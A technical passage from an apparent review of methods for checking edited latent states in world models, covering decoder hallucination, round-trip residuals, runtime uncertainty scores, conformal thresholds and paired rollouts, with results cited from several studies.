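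*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports a related failure in a world model with 350 million parameters. Their dataset, MMBench2, has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to Atari games. They trained the model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. The model's tokenizer has an encoder that compresses each frame to 4,096 numbers and a decoder that redraws the frame from them.

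A world model can redraw an unfamiliar image as something closer to its training data, a failure called perceptual hallucination. In one example, the model receives an image of a maze that wasn't in the training data. It redraws the agent and the goal in the right places, but with the walls of a training maze. This happens before the model has predicted anything, and the dynamics model then continues as if those walls were real.

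Hansen and Wang measured reconstruction quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A 10-decibel increase means the mean squared pixel error is ten times smaller.

| Tokenizer | Ten seen tasks | Ten unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.29 | 17.34 |
| After further training on both groups | 39.66 | 38.04 |
| Wan 2.1 VAE, an existing tokenizer trained on far more data | 36.45 | 36.62 |

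The base tokenizer's scores correspond to a typical pixel error of about 1% of the brightness range on seen tasks and 14% on unseen ones. The unseen tasks aren't inherently harder to draw, since Wan 2.1 did equally well on both groups and the base tokenizer nearly closed the gap after further training, so the training data must explain most of the difference. But a low PSNR doesn't show that the wrong images look convincing, because a grey smear would also score badly. The maze example is better evidence that they do.

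These results concern unfamiliar observations, not edited states. An observation passes through the encoder, whereas an edit bypasses it, so the score of 17.34 doesn't predict how well the decoder will draw an edited state. In the maze example, the error may have come from the encoder. If the encoder gave the new maze the code of an old one, the decoder correctly drew the old maze. If the code was new, the decoder replaced unfamiliar walls with familiar ones and could do the same to an edited state. Comparing the new maze's code with those of the training mazes would help distinguish these cases.

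An image decoded from an edited state can likewise be clean and coherent but wrong about the scene. Hansen and Wang could see the mistake because they had the real maze to compare with the decoded image, but a researcher who edits a state has no true image of it unless a reference patch is possible. Hansen and Wang also propose three scores for detecting such failures while the model runs.

A decoder can also add content that the state doesn't contain. In *Do You Remember?* (2026), a diffusion decoder drew blurred faces with recognisable outlines, necks and skin tones from a language model's hidden states. A controlled experiment showed that this structure came from what the decoder had learned about faces in general, although the hidden states had appeared to preserve it from the original pictures.

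Diffusion decoders have an advantage here because they can draw many different images from one state. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) introduced a decoder of this kind for studying image encoders. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025) treats features that stay the same across the samples as present in the representation, and features that vary as absent. The first half of this rule is unreliable, because a decoder trained only on faces will draw a face in every sample, whatever the state contains. The researcher therefore also needs samples from an unrelated state, and should attribute a feature to the original state only if it differs between the two groups.

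### Legal codes that never occur

Some world models restrict every entry of the latent state to a fixed range. Hansen and Wang's encoder uses tanh to keep its outputs between −1 and 1, and *V-MORALS* (2026) applies tanh to the last layer of its dynamics network to keep predictions in the same range. In DreamerV3, each variable in the code z takes one of a fixed set of values.

These restrictions prevent absurd individual values but do little to prevent absurd combinations. A code made of 32 variables with 32 options each has 32³², or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, legal values, and a billion training frames could contain at most a billion of them. Yet the decoder may have received each option in an unfamiliar code thousands of times, so no single input is unusual.

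Suppose all 32 choices record whether a door is open. The decoder draws the door according to the majority of them, while the dynamics model uses only the first. In a state with an open door, a researcher changes the first choice to "closed". The decoder still draws an open door, but the dynamics model predicts that the agent will be blocked. If the researcher instead changes 17 of the other choices, the decoder draws a closed door and the dynamics model predicts that the agent will walk through it. Both edited codes are legal and decode to clear images.

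Clipping an edited state back into the legal range can remove extreme values that might have produced a visibly broken image, but still leave an impossible combination of values.

### Decoders trained apart from the dynamics model

Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM's separate decoder only on the encoded features of real frames. The decoder therefore never learned from predicted or edited states, and its error was not used to train the predictor. Performance got worse when they trained the predictor on that error as well, which is a practical reason to keep the two separate. But because they are separate, a good image mostly shows what the decoder can extract from the features. The predictor may use those features differently or ignore them.

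A decoder must be trained on similar scenes, while a dynamics model must be trained on examples of what each action does in them. In Yu and colleagues' obstacle experiment, the training drives had enough frames to train a decoder but too little variety in steering to train the dynamics model.

Hansen and Wang separated the two kinds of coverage more clearly in further training, where they added 50 episodes for each unseen task and varied how the agent behaved in them. The planning score below runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

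| Further training | PSNR on unseen tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | 0.276 |
| Episodes in which the agent took no action | 34.74 | 0.163 |
| Episodes from an expert policy | 35.86 | 0.362 |

Episodes without any action made the reconstructions far more accurate, but planning got worse. The expert's episodes improved the images by only about another decibel, yet the planning score more than doubled. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the exact values are uncertain, but the large improvement in the images clearly didn't produce a similar improvement in planning.

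Hansen and Wang also trained the dynamics model alone on episodes of random actions. The PSNR stayed at 17.21, but the predictions began to depend more on the actions. Shuffling the actions now multiplied the prediction error by 1.73, up from 1.29 before this training. The dynamics model had learned something about the new tasks that couldn't be seen in the reconstructions.

### Poor images from usable states

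A bad decoded image can be just as misleading. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) built LeWAM, a model trained without a decoder to predict future latent states and a robot's actions. They gave each task moving distractors that did not affect it. After training, they froze the model and fitted a convolutional decoder to its latent states.

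On Push-T, the decoder drew the T-shaped block in the right place but blurred its rotation. The blur also appeared in images decoded from real frames, so the model's predictions didn't cause it. The distractors were almost completely missing from the imagined frames. On Lift, in which a robot arm picks up an object, the distractor boxes were missing or in the wrong place.

These images showed the scene poorly, but the model's policy still succeeded in 94% of attempts on Lift, so its states contained enough information for that task. Linear probes could recover nothing about the distractors' positions on either task, and Hegde and colleagues attribute the misplaced boxes to the decoder. The images therefore contained objects whose positions the state didn't record.

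The blurred rotation is harder to interpret because the angle may be missing from the state or the decoder may be too weak to extract it. In either case, a decoder that minimises squared pixel error draws something like an average of the possible images. On Push-T, linear probes explained 81% of the combined variance in the agent's position and the block's position and angle, but this combined figure doesn't show how much information about the angle the state contains.

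Sometimes an object missing from the decoded image has also been lost from the state. *MotionJEPA* (2026) found that images decoded from LeWM often showed the background clearly but lost the objects that mattered, particularly in a cube-moving task and in TwoRoom, a task of moving between two rooms. Probes for the physical state gave results consistent with the images. Yet *LePlanner* (2026) trained a different decoder on a released LeWM model for TwoRoom, and that decoder reproduced frames from held-out episodes almost perfectly, at 54.8 decibels. The two results may involve different LeWM training runs as well as different decoders, so they don't settle how much LeWM loses. But they show why a researcher should try more than one decoder before concluding that the state has lost an object.

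### What to ask of a decoded image

A decoded image can show that the state contains certain visible information in a form the decoder can use. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the planner often failed, but the predicted states still decoded to recognisable scenes that closely matched the true future. The paper concludes that a complete loss of visual information was unlikely to be the cause, and examines the planning instead.

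An image can't show that the state will lead to correct predictions. In one TwoRoom rollout from *LePlanner*, the decoder was almost perfect, but the imagined agent got stuck against a wall while the real one went through the doorway. Alrasheed and colleagues decoded a rollout in which the imagined agent ended up in a part of the maze that the real one never visited.

A predicted state can also be wrong even when it is close to the training data. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines plans that the model predicted would succeed but that failed when executed. On a navigation task called Wall, the predicted final states of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as real frames were. On a cube-moving task, the same was true of 95% of the failing plans.

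Before relying on an image of an edited state, a researcher should ask:

- Would the edited variable be visible in a single frame? For velocity or friction, even a perfect image can't confirm the edit.
- How well does the decoder redraw real frames of the intended situation? Encoding and decoding a real frame shows the decoder's own error, and *LePlanner* compares imagined frames with these reconstructions as well as with the originals. The test frames should come from new data. Its Push-T decoder had 7.1 times less error than simply drawing the average image when the test frames came from the same pool as the training frames, but only 3.7 times less on fresh frames.
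- Does the feature also appear when the decoder receives an unrelated state? If the decoder draws a door every time, a door in the edited image is no evidence that the edit added one.
- Did the intended object change, and did everything else stay the same? The error should be measured around the object as well as over the whole image. An agent that occupies 10 × 10 pixels covers only 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image, so it could vanish with almost no effect on the average. If a reference patch is available, its decoded image shows what should have changed.
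- What happens as the edit gets larger? The researcher can apply a continuous edit in ten small steps and decode each one. If a ball moves steadily across the image, the decoder is following the edit. If the image stays the same for six steps and then becomes a different training scene, the decoder may be replacing unfamiliar states with familiar pictures.

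## Decoding the state and encoding the image again

A researcher who has decoded an edited state can feed the image back into the encoder and measure how far the new latent state is from the edited one. For a model without memory, this round-trip residual is:

r(z) = ‖z − Encode(Decode(z))‖

Here z is the whole latent state. If the decoder drops part of an edit or replaces it with something typical of its training data, the encoder usually can't recover that part from the image, so the residual is large. The check doesn't require a real image of the edited situation.

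The residual can reveal that a decoder switches sharply between familiar pictures. In the earlier maze example, codes of −1 and +1 stood for two mazes, and a code of 0.3 produced a crisp picture of the second. The encoder would turn that picture into +1, leaving a residual of 0.7. If the decoder blended the mazes instead, the encoder might map the blend back to 0.3, leaving a residual near zero. The researcher would then have to look at the picture to notice the half-transparent walls.

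### How to compute it

1. Decode the edited state and keep the image at full precision, since saving it as a compressed file would alter it.
2. Encode the image. If the encoder outputs a distribution, use its mean or its probabilities instead of a random sample.
3. Subtract the result from the edited state. Divide each entry of the difference by its typical size for natural states, so that a few noisy entries don't dominate, and take the norm.
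4. Do the same for natural states from held-out episodes and set a conformal threshold.
5. Check which entries or image patches contribute most to the edited state's residual.

The fourth step matters because natural states have residuals too. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) shows that an ordinarily trained VAE doesn't consistently re-encode typical images from its own decoder. According to *Embrace the Gap* (2022), the residual should be small when the noise that a VAE assumes in its images is close to zero, because the mean of the best encoder then approaches the exact inverse of the decoder. A trained network may be far from that limit, so only a comparison with natural states can show whether a given residual is large.

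Some world models have no decoder, but a researcher can train one afterwards. *Mind the Gap* did this for LeWorldModel, keeping the world model frozen.

### The residual in the invented example

In the invented example with position p and velocity v, the decoder draws only the position. Suppose the encoder recovers the position correctly and estimates the velocity as 0.9p, the average velocity at that position. The round trip then turns (p, v) into (p, 0.9p), and the residual is |v − 0.9p|.

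| State | (p, v) | After the round trip | Residual | Squared residual ÷ 0.19 | p² | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (1, 1) | (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Edit A | (2, 2) | (2, 1.8) | 0.2 | 0.21 | 4 | 4.21 |
| Edit B | (1, −1) | (1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Edit C | (4, 3.6) | (4, 3.6) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The last column is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which splits into the two columns before it, as shown earlier:

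d² = p² + (v − 0.9p)²/0.19

The second term is the squared residual divided by 0.19, the variance of velocity among natural states with the same position. The round trip therefore measures whether the velocity fits the position, but not how unusual the position is.

If the natural states are Gaussian, about 95% have a residual below 0.85. Edit B's residual is far above that, so the check detects its mismatched parts. Edit C has a perfect score, and so would the state (100, 90). A real encoder might misread an object drawn that far out, which would raise the residual, but a researcher shouldn't rely on this. A distance score is a better test for extreme values.

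A large residual also isn't necessarily worse than a small one. In the earlier door example, the decoder follows the majority of 32 choices and the dynamics model uses only the first. Suppose the encoder sets all 32 choices to match the image. If a researcher changed only the first choice, the image would stay the same and the re-encoded code would differ from the edited one in one choice. If the researcher instead changed 17 of the others, the image would change and the codes would differ in 15 choices. Both edited codes are impossible, but only the one with the smaller residual changes what the dynamics model predicts. This is why the fifth step is to examine individual entries.

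### When the encoder also reads memory

An RSSM complicates the round trip because its decoder takes both the memory h and the code z, and its encoder reads h along with the image. The encoder returns only a new code, so the round trip never recomputes h.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor and a researcher edits both h and z to represent a staircase. The decoder draws a staircase, and the encoder receives that image with the edited h and returns a code for a staircase. The residual is small even though the agent could not have reached the staircase in one step. In the worst case, the encoder relies almost entirely on h, and any code that h predicts will pass the test regardless of what the image shows.

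For discrete codes, −log q(z | h, x̂) is a better score than the norm, where x̂ is the decoded image and q is the encoder's distribution. The score is high when the encoder assigns the edited code a low probability. Comparing the edited code with a newly sampled one would add a lot of noise. If a code has 32 binary choices, each with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, two samples from the same distribution differ on about 15 choices on average.

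The researcher also has to decide which memory to give the encoder.

| Memory given to the encoder | What a low score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The edited h | The code fits the edited memory and the image | The edited memory vouches for itself |
| The h from before the edit | The model could have chosen this code on seeing the image at this moment | It doesn't test an edited h |
| An empty memory | The code fits the image alone | Information that normally comes from memory counts as a mismatch |

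Zollicoffer and colleagues use an empty memory for a related purpose, to measure how much the image contributes to the code without any history. An empty memory is normal only at the start of an episode, so natural states from later steps need to go through the same procedure for comparison. When an edit changes h, reporting the score with both the edited and the empty memory is safer than reporting only one. If the score is low only with the edited memory, the apparent consistency may come from the edit itself.

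### False alarms from information an image can't carry

Even a natural state can have a large residual if it contains something that a single image doesn't show. An object that has just bounced off the right-hand wall is on the right and moving left. Its state could be (1, −1), the same as edit B, but the encoder would infer a velocity of 0.9. Conformal calibration limits how often natural states raise an alarm overall, but nearly every bounce can still raise one.

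The problem is worse when position gives no information about velocity. The encoder's best estimate is then always the average velocity, 0, so the residual is the object's speed. The score would flag fast objects and pass slow ones, whether or not anyone had edited them. Objects hidden behind a wall and the time left in a game cause similar problems.

One remedy is to score only what the image determines. Tian and colleagues faced a similar problem when going from planned actions to predicted states and back to actions. Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. On the navigation task TwoRoom, a small network given both states recovered the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but its guesses for the single actions were no better than their average. Penalising errors in the single actions would therefore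 have penalised good plans. They compare only the sums instead, and adding a penalty for differences between the sums to one planner raised its success rate on Wall from 39% to 76%.

For latent states, the researcher can measure how well the round trip recovers each entry of natural states and drop the entries it recovers badly. But this may discard an entry that the test needs. In the invented example, the round trip recovers position perfectly and velocity only partly. Dropping velocity would remove the false alarm for the bounce, but every state, including edit B, would then have a residual of 0.

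Another remedy is to use several images. The researcher lets the model continue from the edited state for a few steps, decodes each frame, and feeds the frames through the model's ordinary update. In an RSSM, this also produces a new memory to compare with the one in the rollout. With positions of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the encoder can infer that the velocity is −1, so the bouncing object passes. The single-image check flagged edit B because its velocity is rare at that position, but B passes here because the frames show its motion correctly and the encoder no longer has to infer velocity from a single image. The multi-image check is better for testing whether the model can represent the edited motion, but a density score is also needed to test whether that motion is common.

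### Hansen and Wang's three runtime scores

Hansen and Wang used the round-trip residual to predict when their world model would fail, including when it redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. They applied it to the next latent state that the dynamics model predicted. They also used two other scores that need no labels or extra training:

- Flow instability measures how much the dynamics model's answer changes while it is computing it. The model starts from random noise and refines it into the next latent state over eight small steps. At each step it estimates the finished state. The score is the average change in that estimate during the second half of the steps.
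- Variation between noise seeds measures how much the predicted next state varies when the model starts from different random noise, with the same past and the same action.

Variation between seeds resembles ensemble disagreement, except that every prediction comes from the same network. Hansen and Wang treat this variation as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it can also reflect real randomness, and with only one network the score can't separate the two.

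All three scores rise when a lot is moving, even if the model predicts well. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by scene motion, the root-mean-square change in the latent state from one step to the next. Suppose a fast game has a residual of 0.6 and a scene motion of 0.6, while a slow one has a residual of 0.3 and a scene motion of 0.1. The corrected scores are 1 and 3, so the slow game is more suspicious.

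They tested the corrected scores on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. They measured rollout quality as the PSNR of the predicted frames minus the PSNR obtained by repeating the last real frame. Each of the three scores had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this measure, so higher scores went with worse rollouts.

They also tested whether the scores could identify two kinds of failure. In the first, the model ignores actions, meaning that shuffling the actions raises its prediction error by no more than 10%. In the second, the rollout is no better than repeating the last frame.

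| Score | AUROC, actions ignored | AUROC, no better than repeating the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual ÷ motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability ÷ motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between seeds ÷ motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |

These scores are high, but scene motion alone identified the second kind of failure slightly better than the round-trip residual did. This is probably because repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, so slow tasks count as failures more easily. Dividing by a small amount of motion also raises the scores of slow tasks, so some of the corrected scores' success may come from the motion they are divided by.

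The AUROCs also appear to show how well the scores separate tasks, rather than moments within a task. For this analysis, Hansen and Wang divided each flow instability score by the average scene motion for its task, which raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.868. Dividing every score in a task by the same number can't change their order within that task, so the improvement must come from comparisons between tasks.

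Dividing by the task's average motion would not change the ranking within a single environment, so this correction is of limited use to a researcher who edits states in only one. The researcher could instead divide by the typical motion of natural states in the intended situation, or compare the edit with states that have a similar speed.

Some evidence suggests that the residual is useful within a task. Hansen and Wang mapped it across the positions of the agent or a key object in four tasks and found that high residuals were concentrated where the training data had few visits. They also used it as a reward for exploring ten new tasks. After further training on 50 of the resulting episodes per task, the model's planning score was 0.325, compared with 0.228 after training on episodes of random actions. The difference is uncertain because there were again only three test episodes per task.

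A low residual doesn't show that the dynamics model works. The further training on episodes without any action reduced the corrected residual from 3.77 to 1.49 but made planning worse on the ten new tasks. A general-purpose encoder and decoder that redraw new scenes well, such as Wan 2.1, could produce a low residual without further training, even if the dynamics model works poorly.

All of these results are for states the model predicted, so the correlation of 0.80 may not hold for edited states, which may contain different errors. A researcher can still compute all three scores after an edit if the dynamics model generates its predictions from noise. The residual tests the edited state directly, but the other two scores test the prediction that follows, so the researcher first has to put the edited state into the model's recent history.

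### Training a generator to pass the check

*Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the round trip to states that nobody observed, which makes it closer to editing. It adds a generator to DreamerV3 that invents starting states for imagined practice. The generator searches for valuable or uncertain states, and a penalty discourages unrealistic ones. One part of the penalty is the KL divergence between the re-encoded state and the invented one. The other grows with the dynamics model's uncertainty about what happens next.

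Removing the whole penalty sharply reduced performance, and the agent no longer beat ordinary DreamerV3. This suggests that some restriction on invented states is necessary, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the round trip, because the uncertainty term was also removed.

Xu and colleagues also report that the consistency error of the invented states was 43.5 times smaller than that of ordinary transitions. This gap is suspicious because the generator trained directly on the penalty, so it may have found states that are easy to decode and encode without being especially realistic. The paper's proof that value estimates stay accurate uses the round-trip error to measure distance from realistic states, but in the invented example, the state (100, 90) is far from every natural state and has no round-trip error.

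A researcher who searches for an edit with a small residual likewise needs another check that the search didn't use.

A round trip can also go forward and backward in time. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) uses the cycle error of a bidirectional diffusion model to predict the model's errors in simulating magnetised fluids. Discarding the 20% of predictions with the highest expected error reduced the average error of the rest by 15%, compared with 5% for discarding the latest predictions instead. The cycle error also separated an unfamiliar vortex from all 50 familiar simulations after five and ten steps, but this was only one unfamiliar case.

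### Checks that need the next real observation

A more direct way to find a mistake is to compare a prediction with what happens next. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) did this in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. They had DreamerV3 predict 16 steps ahead, then averaged the differences between the predicted values and those measured over the same steps. In one test, they increased gravity by 50% while a simulated figure was walking. The figure kept falling, and the prediction error rose with each fall. In another, they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked on impact and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had regained its balance.

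Zollicoffer and colleagues need only one new observation. Their score, described earlier, measures how much the observation changes the model's predicted code. They also propose an alarm rule that has no threshold to tune:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

Here x is the new observation and h₀ is an empty memory. The left side is the surprise that remains when the model predicts the code from its memory. The right side measures how much the image helps when the model has no memory. In a familiar situation, the model should already predict the code well from its memory, so the left side should be smaller. In the unchanged Atari games and control tasks, the rule raised false alarms at most 1% of the time, while an existing ensemble method averaged about 31% in the games and 28% in the control tasks.

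They also compared decoded images instead of codes, which usually worked less well. When they removed the enemies from the Atari game Seaquest, the AUROC was 0.962 with codes and 0.678 with images. They suggest that pixel differences are a poor measure of differences in meaning, which is another reason to encode the decoded image back into a latent state before scoring it.

These methods rarely work for a counterfactual edit because the next real observation comes from the unedited situation. Suppose a researcher moves a ball from left to right in the latent state. The environment hasn't changed, so the next frame still shows the ball on the left. A successful edit would produce a large error, while an edit that had no effect on the model's prediction could produce a small one. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that even an ordinary prediction error can't be detected until the true future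 is observed, and for most edits that future is never observed.

If the researcher can stage the intended situation for a reference patch, the simulator can also supply the frames that follow. Otherwise, the decoded image has to be used in place of the observation, as in the round trip. Because the model generated that image, it can't reveal a mistake that the encoder and decoder share. Before relying on the residual for edits that can't be staged, the researcher can compute it for edits that can, and measure its rank correlation with the real prediction error.

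## Following the scores along a rollout

Researchers usually edit a latent state to see how the rollout changes, such as whether a car brakes ten steps after they change its distance to a wall. The states in the rollout can look unusual at first and ordinary a few steps later, or the other way round, so it makes sense to compute the scores at every step.

### Running paired rollouts

Scores change along any rollout, edited or not. To isolate the effect of the edit, the researcher needs a second rollout that differs only in the edit:

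1. Save the latent state just before the edit, the list of future actions, and the random numbers the model will use at each step.
2. Run the model from the unedited state for, say, 15 steps.
3. Apply the edit and run the model again with the same actions and random numbers.
4. At each step, record every score for both rollouts. Also record the distance between their latent states and the difference in the variable of interest, such as the car's speed.
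5. Do the same for the control edits and, if possible, for a reference patch.
6. Run the model from natural states in other episodes, and compare the edited rollout's score at step 10 with their scores at step 10.

Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, formally define such pairs for video world models. They point out that the starting frame, the actions and the noise fully determine a rollout. Because the model generated the unedited rollout, the researcher can store the exact noise instead of inferring it from a recording.

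Suppose a model predicts that a door will open with probability 0.60, and opens it if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that value. If the number is 0.55, the door opens, and it still opens if an edit lowers the probability to 0.58. With a new number, such as 0.70, the door would stay shut, and the researcher might blame the edit even though it changed the probability by only 0.02. In the earlier example of a code with 32 binary choices, two samples differed on about 15 of them without any edit.

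Reusing the random seed isn't always enough, because one extra draw in the edited rollout shifts all the later numbers. Ma and colleagues index the noise by time step, so step 12 always uses the noise stored for step 12. In a small grid-world example, they change the actions partway through. The parts of the picture that the new actions couldn't affect stay nearly identical with shared noise, but show random differences with separate noise.

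One set of random numbers still gives only one possible future. Yao and colleagues used three sets, and in four of the nine combinations of world model and task, which of their editing methods performed best depended on the set.

Using the same actions in both rollouts isolates the edit's effect on the dynamics. If the policy chooses new actions in the edited rollout, the two rollouts also separate because the agent behaves differently. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026), which analyses how errors spread through imagined rollouts, includes a separate term for this effect in its error bound. But replayed actions can stop making sense after an edit, such as steering for a bend that is no longer there. To see what the agent would do, a researcher can run a second pair of rollouts in which the policy chooses its own actions.

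If a simulator is available, the real futures can be paired too. In Liu and Chen's collision study, both versions of an episode share the same physical history and observation noise until the velocity changes.

The gap between two rollouts can grow even when the dynamics model is correct. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true simulator of a pole on a cart as the dynamics model and added noise only to the encoder. The predicted and encoded states still diverged badly, because the exact dynamics amplified the small initial errors. An edit to a nearly balanced pole could have a large effect for the same reason.

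### One false-alarm rate for the whole rollout

A threshold that flags 5% of natural states at a single step flags a much larger share of natural rollouts when applied at every step. With 15 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Neighbouring steps are closely correlated, so the real figure is probably lower, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 75%.

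The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the 15 steps, allowing 0.33% at each step. This works regardless of how the steps depend on each other, but it requires at least 299 calibration rollouts. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that such bounds can be overly conservative.

It is usually better to compute the conformal threshold from the highest score in each natural rollout. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves that this works. A rollout stays below the threshold at every step exactly when its maximum does, and the maxima are exchangeable if the rollouts are. A 5% rate then requires at least 19 rollouts, each from a different episode.

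The maximum score can miss early anomalies when scores naturally grow with time. Suppose disagreement is typically 0.1 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 15, and the threshold for the maximum is 0.8. An edit that scores 0.4 at step 1 has four times the typical disagreement but stays below the threshold. Dividing each score by its typical value at that step corrects for this. The edit then scores 4 at step 1, while the maximum for a natural rollout might rarely exceed 2.

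*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) uses an optimiser to choose a weight for each time step. It fits the weights on one group of calibration trajectories and sets the threshold on another, because using the same group for both would break exchangeability. The typical values in the simpler method should likewise come from episodes that aren't used to set the threshold.

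Taking a maximum over many steps also raises the threshold, which makes the test less sensitive to a problem that appears only at the moment of the edit. A researcher who cares most about the edited state could allow a 2.5% false-alarm rate for that state and 2.5% for all the later steps together.

### Why a falling score is ambiguous

In the invented example, edit B changes the state from (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the edited state has a squared Mahalanobis distance d² of 20. Suppose one dynamics model keeps the position p at 1 and halves the mismatch v − 0.9p at each step. A second model keeps the velocity unchanged and moves an object with velocity −1 left by 0.5 at each step.

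| Step | First model, (p, v) | d² | Second model, (p, v) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 20 | (1, −1) | 20 |
| 1 | (1, −0.05) | 5.75 | (0.5, −1) | 11.3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.43) | 2.19 | (0, −1) | 5.26 |
| 3 | (1, 0.66) | 1.30 | (−0.5, −1) | 1.84 |
| 4 | (1, 0.78) | 1.07 | (−1, −1) | 1.05 |

The distance falls to about 1 in both cases, but for different reasons. The first model is erasing the edit, with the velocity difference between its edited and unedited rollouts halving at each step, from 2 to 0.125. In the second model, the object keeps moving left, as the researcher intended, and reaches a place where moving left is normal.

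If we started scoring one step late, we would miss the problem in the first model. If the natural states are Gaussian, 95% of them have a d² below 5.99, and the edited rollout is already below that after one step, at 5.75.

The researcher can learn more from two other distances, one to the unedited rollout and one to a rollout that starts from a reference patch.

| Distance to the unedited rollout | Distance to the reference-patch rollout | Likely explanation |
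|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Stays large | The model erases this edit but would have kept the real situation |
| Stays large | Small or shrinking | The edit leads where a real observation would have led |
| Shrinks | Shrinks | All the rollouts converge, so the change makes little lasting difference in this model |
| Stays large | Stays large | The edited rollout has gone somewhere else |

The invented example belongs in the third row. Its entire state is (1, −1), so a reference patch for that situation would be identical to the edit, and the first model would erase it just as quickly. Only a comparison with the real future could show whether the velocity should have recovered.

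The first model is contractive, meaning it shrinks the difference between two states at each step. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses how this affects prediction errors. If a transition multiplies differences by less than 1, the accumulated error stays bounded. At exactly 1 the error grows at most linearly, and above 1 the bound on it grows geometrically. After ten steps, a factor of 0.5 leaves a thousandth of the original difference, 0.9 leaves 35%, and 1.1 makes it 2.6 times as large.

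A model that damps its errors will tend to damp edits too, including realistic ones. For part of its latent state, *Koopman Dreamer* limits the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step. Smaller values weaken disturbances, while values near 1 preserve slowly changing and oscillating information. In a trained network, the factor also depends on the direction of the edit, the situation and the actions, so one edit may fade while another of the same size grows.

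### RSSM rollouts that drift to familiar states

Berger and colleagues found evidence of a more misleading pattern, in which a rollout moves to familiar states while its predictions get worse. They trained RSSMs on four simulated tasks, which involved swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. For each task, they trained one version with a continuous code z and another with discrete choices, five times each.

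For each training run, Berger and colleagues used their five-member ensemble to select the ten starting states with the highest disagreement and the ten with the lowest, then ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each. The policy chose its actions based on the imagined states, and they carried out the same actions in the simulator to find the true body positions.

Disagreement was high at first in rollouts from unfamiliar starts, but it quickly fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar starts. The error in body position kept growing in both. So after the first few steps, low disagreement didn't mean that a rollout had begun in a familiar state or that its predictions were accurate.

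Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew the average movement at each location to see where the rollouts went. They found that rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the paths that ordinary rollouts follow, and called this attractor behaviour. A model that predicted joint positions and velocities directly, without images, instead became unstable from an unfamiliar start, but its uncertainty stayed high, which at least served as a warning.

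This drift may also explain the overestimated rewards mentioned earlier. Berger and colleagues suggest that the agent tends to perform well in the familiar regions, which is plausible because a skilled policy collects much of the training data. Suppose a researcher edits a walking robot's state so that the robot is falling, and the rollout drifts back to ordinary walking. Disagreement would be low, the decoded images would look normal and the predicted reward would recover. The researcher might conclude that the agent can recover from a fall, even though the model only replaced the fall with familiar walking.

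The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. The two-dimensional plots show selected rollouts from the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe them as observations, not definitive findings. Disagreement was also likely to fall somewhat because they selected the states where it was highest, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But that can't explain why the position error grew. The reward results came from random starting states, so they don't establish that the attractor caused the overestimates.

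Researchers had not edited any of the starting states, but the warning probably applies to edited states too. A drop in disagreement after an edit to an RSSM is not a sign that the model has recovered.

### Disagreement over longer rollouts in DINO-WM

Khan and Šiljak found no such attractor in DINO-WM. They gave the predictors one real frame and a list of actions, then let them run on their own predictions for up to 50 steps. Disagreement rose at a roughly constant rate throughout instead of falling or levelling off.

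Disagreement became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong as the rollout went on. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15, and its AUROC for identifying the worst quarter of predictions fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Starting with three real frames instead of one made no difference to the ranking.

Combining all the steps into one correlation would have hidden much of this decline. Both disagreement and error grow with time, so late predictions tend to score high on both. Khan and Šiljak found that the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. Among predictions from the same step, the correlation between disagreement and error was between 0.19 and 0.28. This is the main reason to compare an edited rollout at step 10 with natural rollouts at step 10.

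When the rollouts used unfamiliar action sequences, the typical position error by step 10 was 99 pixels, compared with 38 for familiar ones, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as high. By step 50, disagreement was lower than for familiar sequences. So even when disagreement rises along every rollout, the worse of two rollouts can have the lower disagreement.

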